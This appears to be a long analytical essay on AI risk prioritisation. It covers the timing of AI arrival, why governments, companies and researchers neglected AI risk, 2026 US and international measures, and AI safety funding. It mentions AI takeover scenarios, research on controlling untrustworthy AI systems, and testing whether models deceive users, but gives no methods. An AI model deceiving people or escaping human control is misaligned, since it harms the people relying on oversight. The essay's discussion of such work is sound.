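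But AI may arrive too late to help with some problems. A small group could use moderately capable AI to take over a country before anyone built a system that could stop them, and the group would then control the more capable AI too. Human decisions could also become a bottleneck. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum.

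Some opportunities may also disappear before AI can help. Governments are already setting rules for autonomous weapons, and early rules can last. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Treaties can take years to negotiate, officials take time to train, and a politician elected today may still be in office when the important decisions are made.

Agreements to share power may be possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them, so both could gain by promising now to share. Once one country had won, it would have no reason to make that promise. It might also have little reason to keep a promise it had made earlier, and MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such commitments credible would be very difficult.

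Other early work could affect who gets help from AI, and when. When the paper was written, civil servants in sensitive American and British posts couldn't easily use the best publicly available models. Changing the rules that limit their access would let governments get AI advice sooner. Developers are also deciding whether AI systems should flatter politicians or challenge them, and whether those systems should refuse to help someone seize power.

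Supporters of several of these proposals need less foresight than Garfinkel's Englishman did. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system for now. Its supporters don't have to know the best way to settle space, because the agreement would leave that choice to people who know more. Other proposals are harder to judge. Combining all advanced AI development into one project might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would also give the people who ran the project enormous power, so someone who supported it could easily do lasting harm.

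### If human-level AI arrives soon

Short forecasts partly weaken Garfinkel's objection. If people could hand over control within ten years, an altruist in 2026 has to predict how her work will affect the 2030s, not the next millennium, and lock-in could make the effect last longer. But she still has to judge which outcome would be better, and she has less time to work that out. Short forecasts also make Christiano's argument more urgent, because today's companies and governments would be more likely to still hold power when influence became fixed.

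The case for saving becomes much weaker. At 5% a year, money grows by only 28% in five years and 63% in ten. If the opportunities are otherwise equally good, waiting ten years is worthwhile only if the chance of missing the decisive moment is below about 39%. Someone who accepts the expert panel's rough 20% chance of AGI by 2039 could still decide to save, while someone who accepts the November forecasts probably shouldn't. In Christiano's model, however, owning wealth when shares became fixed would itself bring lasting influence, so a donor who expected governments to keep protecting property rights might want to hold some investments throughout the transition.

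Short forecasts also weaken Ord's case for early growth, because new recruits may not finish their training in time. They make research on specific systems more valuable, because the most dangerous systems will probably resemble current ones. They also add urgency to MacAskill and Moorhouse's case for acting before opportunities disappear, though some may already have gone. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the American president who took office in January 2025 will still be in power. It would be too late to influence who holds that office, but people could still brief his advisers.

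Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when human-level AI will arrive, and that altruists should take this uncertainty into account when choosing their combined portfolio of work. A reader of his 2014 essay pointed out that one person's work can matter more if AI comes early, because fewer other people will have contributed by then. Altruists therefore need not divide their money in proportion to the probability of each date.

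Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI arrives after the field has spent $1 billion, and a 90% chance that it arrives after $20 billion. Under logarithmic returns, an extra dollar is worth 20 times as much in the early case. A dollar that helps only in the early case then has an expected value of 0.1 × 20 = 2, compared with 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for one that helps only in the late case. The early case therefore deserves more attention than its probability suggests, if someone can spend the dollar usefully in time.

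## Why governments, companies and academics paid little attention, and what changed

According to premise 3, actors with ordinary motives will do too little to manage the transition. Spending on a problem can be low either because people had weak incentives to deal with it or because they had good reason to ignore it, so an altruist needs to know which explanation fits AI.

### Weak incentives

*Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, tries to explain why governments had done so little about dangerous new technologies. Seven researchers, including Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, wrote the brief, which covers AI, engineered diseases, climate engineering and small-scale manufacturing of weapons.

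They argued first that safety is a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion and prevents $20 billion of expected harm, with the benefit spread across countries in proportion to income. A country with 2% of world income would gain $400 million, which is less than the programme costs, so it would rather leave the programme to someone else. If every country is that small and reasons the same way, none of them will fund it.

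The public-good explanation works less well for the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are. The brief claims that even a large country captures only a small proportion of the value, but the United States has about a quarter of world income, so it would gain $5 billion and should pay for the whole programme out of self-interest. Something else must explain why its government also did little.

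A company usually has less reason than a large country to pay for safety. Suppose an AI company could delay a product for more testing, which would lose it $200 million in sales but remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of damage. The delay would be worth $1 billion to the world. But if the company would suffer only 1% of the damage, the delay would be worth just $10 million to the company, far less than the sales it would lose. And if a rival releases an equally dangerous product in the meantime, the delay may not even make the world safer.

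Making the company pay for the damage it causes has a limited effect, because it can't lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth. The delay would therefore still be worth only $100 million to it. The Oxford researchers suggested requiring institutes that do dangerous research to insure themselves against catastrophic accidents, but an insurer couldn't pay out $10 trillion either.

Safety rules also impose large costs on a few companies and spread small benefits over everyone else. A company that expects to lose $500 million is far more likely to hire lobbyists than a citizen who would be very slightly safer. When the rules work, nobody can identify the accidents they prevented. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a recent example. By spring 2026 Leading the Future, a network of political fundraising groups backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, claimed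 to have raised $140 million.

Short terms give politicians even less reason to act. Suppose a programme reduces a risk by the same amount in each of the next 40 years. A politician with a four-year term has to find the money now, but only a tenth of the benefit arrives before the next election. If the programme prevents human extinction, most of the people who benefit haven't been born, and they can't vote, lobby or buy anything.

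Finally, governments usually act on a danger after it has caused a disaster, but a catastrophe that destroys civilisation leaves nobody to learn from it. According to the Future of Humanity Institute brief, a few well-informed speculators in an ordinary market can change the price of an unfamiliar risk that everyone else ignores, but countries that pay for safety together must first agree on how large the risk is, so one sceptical government can delay the others.

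These explanations fit catastrophes better than unemployment. People who lose their jobs know it and can vote, so politicians have a motive to help them. The imbalance in lobbying still applies, because a tax on income from AI would cost a few companies a great deal. Competition between countries also applies if investors can move their money to wherever taxes are lowest.

### Why computer scientists wrote so little

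Academics don't have to win elections or please shareholders, so their silence needs a different explanation. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed the risk of extinction from AI explicitly and at length. They suggested four reasons:

- The problem involves so many people, now and in the future, that one researcher can't easily take it on.
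- Computer scientists weren't in the habit of writing about the harm their inventions might do.
- Most of the relevant research also helps with smaller problems, and researchers find it easier to explain it that way.
- The idea first became popular through science fiction, and sensational press coverage put some academics off.

The second reason is a professional norm, which people can change. Critch and Krueger quote a 2018 proposal by Brent Hecht and colleagues, who compared their field to a medical profession that wrote only about the benefits of its treatments. Hecht's group wanted peer reviewers to insist that researchers discuss the possible harms of their work. Karnofsky had a similar impression in 2016, when he wrote that the culture and institutions of AI research gave people little incentive to engage with the risks.

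The third reason suggests that the field was less neglected than it seemed, because some relevant work was labelled as something else. For example, a paper on how to stop a household robot from breaking things while it cleans might also help with much more capable systems, but someone who searches for papers on extinction won't find it.

Supporters of the cause also did little to attract public interest. According to Transformer, they worked mostly through private meetings with researchers, executives and officials, partly because they feared publicity would start a race to build the technology. That fear had some basis, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, contrast this approach with campaigns on climate change and animal welfare, which early on presented their causes as social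 problems instead of technical ones. So the public's lack of interest in the 2010s is only weak evidence about whether people would have cared if supporters had appealed to them.

### Disbelief as a rival explanation

A simpler explanation is that people didn't work on the danger because they didn't believe in it. A government that ignores a harmless technology isn't being short-termist. Supporters of the argument wrote the Oxford brief, and they had an obvious reason to prefer an explanation that blamed incentives.

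A 2016 survey cited by Critch and Krueger suggests that experts did not think the danger was imaginary. It covered researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference. The median respondent gave a 5 percent probability that machines able to outperform people at every task would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give higher priority to research on reducing AI's risks, while 12 percent wanted it to give lower priority.

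But the researchers surveyed may have thought the danger was far off. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that human-level AI would exist within 45 years, and a researcher could reasonably leave a problem that distant to later researchers. It also takes no effort to say in a survey that society should do more. The answers are therefore good evidence that the researchers didn't dismiss the danger as unreal, but much weaker evidence that they thought it couldn't wait.

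Most governments accept that climate change is real and harmful, yet they have cut emissions by less than their own targets require. Weak incentives can evidently hold back action even when experts agree. They could also explain why people neglected AI even if they believed it would matter, though the comparison with climate change doesn't prove this.

The two explanations also lead to different predictions about what governments will do once they accept the danger. If disbelief was the main obstacle, they should pass costly rules fairly soon. If incentives were the main obstacle, we would expect speeches, voluntary promises and cheap measures, while rules that cost powerful companies money keep failing. Delay alone wouldn't tell us which explanation is right, because even popular laws take time to draft. It would be better to compare measures that are equally easy to draft but cost companies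 different amounts.

Disbelief and weak incentives can also reinforce each other. A minister who gains nothing by preparing for AI also gains nothing by reading about it, so he may dismiss the danger without looking into it. An altruist should give little weight to the minister's opinion and much more to that of a researcher who has studied the arguments carefully and rejected them.

### Whether AGI distracts from present harms

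In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp argue that speculation about AGI already gets too much attention. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but think this speculation diverts money and political effort from current harms, such as discrimination by algorithms and the exploitation of people who train AI systems.

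They object partly to the use of expected value. If someone multiplies a 1% risk of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people, no harm to people alive today can outweigh the result. The 1% is also based on expert opinion rather than on how often something has happened. Müller and Spielkamp also think this reasoning suits AI companies. A company can fund research on a hypothetical takeover without losing sales, while a rule about discrimination or water use could cost it money this year.

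The first point is a serious problem for version (a) of premise 5, but not for version (b), which counts only people alive now. The point about companies applies better to safety research than to regulation. A law that lets a government block the release of a dangerous model would cost its developer a lot.

To show that work on AGI crowds out other work, we would also need evidence that efforts on present harms have shrunk, or grown more slowly than they otherwise would have. Müller and Spielkamp offer evidence of influence instead. For example, a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows access to Heinrich's office, but not what the office would have worked on without the adviser.

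Campos and Schiff, by contrast, say that AI ethics, the field concerned with bias, transparency and accountability, has been unusually successful in winning policymakers' attention. Government documents on AI very commonly include long sections about it, they say, although those sections don't in themselves protect anyone from a biased hiring system.

Some people who worry about extinction fear that their own concern will be crowded out. Anton Leicht, a commentator interviewed by Transformer, thinks that a popular movement concerned with jobs, children and data centres might drop existential risk altogether. Both fears are reasonable because legislators have limited time. But some measures, such as independent audits and compulsory accident reporting, could help with both kinds of harm.

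Müller and Spielkamp are more persuasive when they argue that violations of people's rights can weaken democracy, and that a weakened democracy may be less able to cooperate with other countries against a catastrophe. They say that researchers neglect this route to catastrophe because it is harder to model than a machine with the wrong goal. Anyone who takes gradual disempowerment seriously should probably agree.

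### What people had noticed by late 2026

In 2016 Karnofsky expected that if transformative AI came very close, many people would be "intensely aware" of its risks and benefits and would work to reduce the risks. If he was right, premise 3 is weaker than it looks. Nobody knows whether transformative AI is now very close, so the attention AI gets in 2026 is only a partial test of his prediction.

His prediction about awareness has held up well. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press report from December 2026, cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In November, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major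 factor in their choice.

These figures don't show what the voters were worried about. Someone angry about her electricity bill and someone afraid of extinction could have chosen the same answer. In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group, while the public ranks job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance fairly high. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. A data centre is a visible building with identifiable neighbours, which makes it the kind of problem that ordinary politics handles well.

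Company leaders have been more willing to talk about catastrophe. In September 2026 Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, agreement between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. In November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that he found it hard to imagine people staying in control of machines 1,000 times more capable than they are, as reported in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

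The weak-incentives explanation fits Anthropic's choice fairly well. A company can let evaluators in without falling far behind its rivals, but one that slows down alone may lose customers and achieve little.

### Laws, promises and talks

Much less of this attention had turned into law by early December 2026:

| Measure | Legal force | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Control of advanced models |
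| US–China dialogue and incident channel | An agreement to talk | AI's risks and benefits in general |
| Three federal proposals | None yet | Dangerous models |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Dangerous models |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | Binding, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Dangerous models, transparency and copyright |

The White House announced the accord on 29 September, along with an executive order. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On 3 December the companies that signed the accord agreed to some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to hire external safety auditors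 by 31 December and adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the January deadline.

These commitments are more specific than a speech, and outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord "nonbinding", so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. The companies also hire their own auditors, who may hesitate to upset a client.

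Congress has moved faster than it seemed likely to in the early autumn. On 15 September Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described little consensus among legislators and a president opposed to regulation. By 4 December there were three serious proposals, compared by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models:

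- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies. It could also limit how fast a company's models improve, and would make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others.

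The SAFE AI Act would address the weak incentives most directly. If a regulator limits the pace of every American company, a cautious company no longer falls behind its American rivals. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, most of the rules would begin in July 2028, and the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher before then.

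Any of these bills would also need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. With everyone voting, they would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. Some Republicans may join them. One has backed the SAFE AI Act, and another co-chairs a new AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members.

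Some of the resistance is unrelated to how dangerous people think AI is. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

Illinois and New York have acted before Congress by passing AI laws, and an advocate of compulsory audits told WPXI that such state laws were putting pressure on Congress. A national law could weaken them, since legislators haven't agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones, but none of the three federal proposals would override a stricter state law.

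Cooperation between countries has gone less far. In September the US and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either side builds.

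Trump and Xi Jinping met again on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary said they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Chinese state media quoted Xi on the need to keep AI under human control. Trump also said that the US opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

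None of the measures in the table would replace lost wages or share out the income from machines. Crowell & Moring expect the new Congress to consider workers' welfare, but separately from the safety of advanced models. The public worries more about jobs than about extinction, yet the most ambitious bills address dangerous models, possibly because specialists spent years working out proposals for dealing with them. There are few detailed plans for an economy that needs little human work.

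### Which causes of neglect remain

Disbelief explains much less of the neglect than it did in 2016. The heads of leading AI companies now describe the danger in public, and members of both parties have drafted laws against it. But some disbelief remains, and it matters a great deal when the person who holds it has power. Trump calls AI "almost completely good", though he accepts that it needs careful watching, and he can veto a bill that most of Congress supports.

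Short terms of office also matter less if the danger may arrive within them. A US senator elected in November 2026 will serve until January 2033. If an AI catastrophe is likely in the late 2020s, she has reason to prevent it for her own sake and her children's, even if she doesn't care about future generations. This reason is much weaker for harms that build up slowly, such as gradual disempowerment, because each government can still leave them to the next one.

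The lack of experience is now a smaller obstacle, but only for some harms. The intrusions by AI agents in 2026 gave legislators real accidents to investigate, and compulsory reporting would bring more to their attention. Nobody has comparable experience of an AI takeover, or of an economy in which most people's work has no value.

Competition has changed least. A company that delays a product still pays for the delay while everyone shares the benefit, and a voluntary accord doesn't change this. National laws could change it within one country, but American legislators would still worry about Chinese companies. The imbalance in lobbying has narrowed a little, since politicians can now win votes by opposing AI companies. Irreplaceable, a new group that wants to stop companies from developing the most advanced AI, has launched what WPXI calls a seven-figure campaign, though that is less than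 a tenth of what Leading the Future claims to have raised.

Premise 3 is therefore still plausible, but lack of awareness is no longer the main problem. For catastrophic risks, there is little willingness to pass and enforce rules that cost companies money. People already worry about jobs and the distribution of wealth, but few of the necessary policies have even been drafted.

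## How much money and work the problem now receives

In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel guessed that fewer than a hundred people worked on AI with its very long-term effects in mind. By September 2025, about 100 organisations specialised in AI safety or governance. They had the equivalent of roughly 1,100 full-time staff, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, such as testing whether a model will deceive its users, and 500 worked on policy, forecasting or advocacy.

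Some of this growth comes from more inclusive counting. The 1,100 include staff at the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now, which mostly study how AI affects people today. Garfinkel would probably have left them out. The non-technical total rose fivefold in three years to 500, but about half of those people work at organisations that already existed in 2021, so the 2022 total probably missed many of them.

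Roughly 135 of the 1,100 people work for British, European and American government institutes, and about 110 work for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Most of the rest work for nonprofits, universities and start-ups. These numbers are rough. The total includes 10 people at one Berkeley research centre, but a member of the centre thought the true number was nearly twice that. Someone at a Cambridge institute thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant to transformative AI. The total also leaves out academics who study safety under another name and many Chinese groups. Including them might bring it closer to 80,000 Hours' estimate of a few thousand.

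### Annual funding

Funding has grown faster than staff. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (Stephen McAleese, 2023) compiles early estimates and adds up grants from the main funders close to effective altruism. For later years, *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists 11 funders with their past and expected giving.

| Year | Approximate funding | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | All spending on AI safety |
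| 2019 | $40 million | Spending by effective altruists |
| 2022 | $115 million | Grants from four funds close to effective altruism |
| 2025 | $550 million | Grants from the funders in the digest |
| 2026 | $1.8 billion | What those funders expected to give |

The last three rows are sums of separate estimates. The 2022 figure includes about $32 million from the FTX Future Fund, which closed that November when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. Some of its grantees may never have received their money. The 2025 and 2026 figures include some money twice, because funders also give to each other. The 2026 figure is also partly guesswork. For example, $350 million of it is double the amount directed in the first half of the year by Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors.

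Even so, funding has grown about 200-fold since 2017. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar in 2026 would do about a two-hundredth as much good as one in 2017, unless importance or tractability had changed. Both have probably risen, since human-level AI looks closer and researchers can now test their ideas on capable models. But it is hard to believe that together they have risen 200-fold, which is what it would take to offset the growth in funding. An extra dollar could still do a lot of good in 2026, but the argument from neglect is much weaker than it was.

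It has weakened less for workers. If money and people contribute separately, as in the square-root formula that a member of 80,000 Hours suggested, one more worker is worth the field's annual funding divided by its number of workers. In 2022 that was about $290,000. If the number of workers grew by 40% in 2026, its average annual growth over the previous three years, the figure would now be about $1.2 million. This is a rough guide, because companies and governments pay some of the workers, but people appear to have become scarcer relative to money.

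### What the totals leave out

The table covers almost no spending by companies. McAleese estimated that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture spent about $32 million on AI safety in 2023. He multiplied the likely size of each safety team by about twice the typical salary, with the extra covering taxes, offices and computing. For Anthropic, for example, he assumed 10 to 40 people at about $600,000 each. He thought his total was probably too low, because large companies spend much more on computing than nonprofits do.

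It is also unclear who belongs to a safety team. An engineer who trains a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions also makes it easier to sell to businesses. AI companies are now so much larger that including or excluding salaries like hers can greatly change estimates of the field's resources.

Academic work is even harder to count. McAleese estimated that academics contributed between $220,000 and $64 million a year, excluding work that effective altruists pay for. The low figure includes only academics close to effective altruism. Others have argued that universities contribute about as much as effective altruists do, because so many academics study related subjects, such as how to make a model's decisions easier to understand.

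Government grants are also hard to count. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy, so including the full amount would count that $5 million twice. In 2022 the British government's research funder announced about $150 million to train doctoral students in AI. Its priorities included trustworthy AI, health, defence and the creative industries. Including the full grant would more than double the table's figure for 2022, even though many of the students will never work on safety.

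McAleese excluded work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation, so the totals in the table mostly measure efforts to prevent catastrophe from accident or misuse.

### Coefficient Giving's share

More than half of the $1.8 billion comes from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 and had committed $352 million in August alone.

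A commitment can cover several years. Coefficient staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. Together these grants add more than $138 million to commitments, but only about $58 million a year to what the two organisations can spend. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, will also take time to fund work because Resolution has to hire people first.

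Coefficient Giving says that staff time, rather than money, is the main limit on its grantmaking. In May 2026 one of its grantmakers wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new colleague would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. Without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

A reader found this puzzling, because he could immediately name five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million. The grantmaker declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why good ones can still be short of money. Some want less of their income to come from Coefficient. Others could use more money, but Coefficient has better options for spending it, and some are still waiting for someone to assess them. A smaller donor who already knows one of these organisations well could pay for useful work that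 a funder with a billion-dollar budget has missed.

### The advantage for outside donors

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) makes a stronger claim. It says that Coefficient can typically recommend grants to outside donors that are 2–5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of its money. It gives four reasons:

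- Good Ventures turns down some excellent opportunities, including some conservative policy groups.
- Policy groups have more influence if their donors suit their audience. A group that works on European law, for example, benefits from European donors.
- Other donors may notice things that Coefficient misses. It admits that it was slow to expand its technical safety grants.
- The whole field is short of money compared with other large risks.

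The last reason doesn't support the claim. If the whole field is short of money, Good Ventures' dollars also do more good, so outside donors gain no advantage.

The argument that groups need varied donors is more persuasive. Suppose a policy group does 2 units of good per dollar but won't take more than half its income from Good Ventures, whose next-best grant does 1 unit per dollar. An outsider who gives the group $1 does 2 units of good. The gift also lets Good Ventures move $1 from its next-best grant to the group, for a net gain of 1 unit. The outsider's dollar therefore does 3 units of good, three times as much as a marginal dollar from Good Ventures.

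Coefficient was trying to recruit donors when it made this claim, so it had a motive to be optimistic, although it knows more about the available grants than almost anyone. The claim is also a year old. The other funders in the digest gave about $150 million in 2025 and expected to give about $800 million in 2026, so they may already have funded many of the best opportunities. And the advantage is measured against Good Ventures' own marginal grants, so if those get worse as it spends more, outside grants could stay three times as good while doing less good than before.

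Coefficient also estimated that philanthropists gave $9–15 billion to climate work in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024. The funders in the digest gave roughly that much in 2025, so Coefficient was probably using a broader definition. The 2023 climate spending is only five to eight times the $1.8 billion expected in 2026.

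### Pledges from AI companies

The largest new sums have hardly begun to reach anyone. They come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and most take the form of company shares:

| Promise | Approximate value | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's pledge of October 2025 | $25 billion | It has no timetable |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of the company's shares | $75 billion | It has no minimum annual payout |
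| 80% of the equity of Anthropic's seven co-founders | $112 billion | Its value depends on the share price |
| Anthropic staff pledges and the company's matching shares | $76 billion | Staff have to follow through |

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has pledged far more than it has granted. It gave away $7.6 million in 2024 (WTOP, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026) and $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits in 2025 (Observer, *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health*, 2026). In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion over the following year, and it had announced $130 million in grants when the digest was written.

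Much of that money will go to other causes. Health research is one of the foundation's main priorities, and its "AI resilience" programme covers biological threats and children's safety as well as model safety. In October the foundation gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits, which the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes as providers of community services, arts and local journalism. Few of these groups will be preparing society for human-level AI, though they may do much good with AI.

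Anthropic announced its fund in October 2026 and listed on the stock market soon afterwards at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. TechCrunch estimates their pledges at $23 billion plus $53 billion in matching shares, as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

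The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* notes that the Public Benefit Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns. Unlike a charitable foundation, it doesn't have to spend a minimum share of its assets each year or file public tax returns. Anthropic has promised to report on what the fund does, but outsiders can't yet tell how much it will spend or on what.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year to what donors intend to give. Even a small fraction of that could greatly expand work on managing AI's impact. Five percent would be about $1.9 billion a year, roughly what the funders in the digest expected to give in 2026.

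These pledges make a gift today matter less if human-level AI arrives in the late 2030s, because most of the new money will probably arrive in time. If the crucial decisions come in 2027, much of it will arrive too late, and money given now will be more useful because organisations need time to hire people. Some work will probably also be poorly suited to funding from AI companies. A group that audits Anthropic, for instance, would be more credible if its income didn't depend on Anthropic's staff.

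### The comparison with data centres

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investments in 2026, much of it on data centres for AI. That is about 400 times the $1.8 billion in the table, though the ratio doesn't prove that safety is underfunded.

A family with a $400,000 house and $1,000 worth of smoke alarms has the same ratio. Whether they should buy another alarm depends on how much good it would do, which the price of the house doesn't affect very much. Another alarm would be a waste of money if every room already has one, but it could save their lives if the only one they have is in the garage.

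The two figures also cover different things. Capital spending goes on buildings, chips and electrical equipment that companies expect to earn money from for years, and some of it is unrelated to AI. Safety work mostly needs skilled people, who cost less than a data centre but take longer to find. Companies also use some of their computing power for safety research, so part of the $725 billion may count as safety spending.

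The ratio suggests that the world could afford to do more, since one percent of the investment would be about $7 billion, four times the table's total for 2026. But showing that the field is underfunded requires finding good work that nobody is paying for. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and it still turns down some good proposals. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, its staff wrote that perhaps most of the useful activities they could think of had no significant project behind them, mainly because nobody had sent in a promising application. One example was policy advice in important countries that other groups had overlooked. If they are right, the work is neglected, but more money alone won't get it done.

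### Research and advocacy

Funding also differs widely between parts of the field. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, commissioned Dickens to look for neglected work. His report, which covers 34 areas and identifies 77 organisations, concludes that funders neglect advocacy and other efforts to turn research into policy, such as drafting bills and briefing legislators. By a quick estimate, this work received less than 10% as much money as research.

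Groups that exist mainly for advocacy also have few staff. In September 2025, they employed only about 80, or 7%, of the 1,100 people working at specialist organisations. That probably understates the amount of advocacy, because staff at research institutes also talk to politicians. Dickens cites a separate estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that there were three times as many governance researchers as governance advocates.

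Dickens had three months for the review, and he says he closely examined only two of its 34 areas: advocacy about extinction risk, and how to make advanced AI go well for animals. He chose advocacy partly because he already thought it was neglected, and he made no serious attempt to measure how much work went into research. The review is therefore decent evidence that advocacy was short of money, but weak evidence that it was the most neglected part of the field.

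Since he wrote, Congress has also become more open to regulation, and Coefficient has hired someone to lead its policy work in Washington. But people who want binding rules may still have less money than opponents such as Leading the Future.

### Problems other than accidents

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), MacAskill listed problems he thought the movement should take on alongside technical safety, including concentration of power, gradual disempowerment, and damage to public reasoning. Persuasive AI could cause the last of these by making it harder for voters to work out what is true.

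Nobody seems to have reliably counted the money going to these problems, but the available signs suggest it is small. In September 2025 only one of the specialist technical organisations worked mainly on lock-in, and it had two staff. Dickens set aside AI-enabled coups because he saw no clear way to solve the problem before transformative AI arrived. If many donors reason as he did, the low funding partly reflects doubts about tractability.

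Some funders do support work close to the topics on MacAskill's list. *AI safety funder bulletin* describes Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that expected to give $100 million in 2026, as interested in preventing misuse and in "reason & democracy". Longview has a fund for digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have interests of their own. The new corporate money is less likely to help with concentration of power, because a foundation that owns a quarter of OpenAI would have a conflict of interest in funding research on whether OpenAI could become too powerful.

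### Wages, ownership and income after automation

In 2016 Karnofsky believed that economic disruption was already getting somewhat more attention than accidents or misuse. Sam Altman had already pledged $10 million in 2015 to start the research laboratory that became OpenResearch. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes OpenResearch's main project, a $60 million study of unconditional cash payments. Over three years, about 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month, while another 2,000 received $50 a month.

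The payments would have come to about $40 million (1,000 × $1,000 × 36 months, plus 2,000 × $50 × 36 months), so most of the budget went to the participants and much less to research. The study tested what happens when people in an ordinary economy receive extra money, which is only part of what a government would need to know if most people couldn't find work. That government would also have to decide where the money should come from and how to stop a later government from taking it away.

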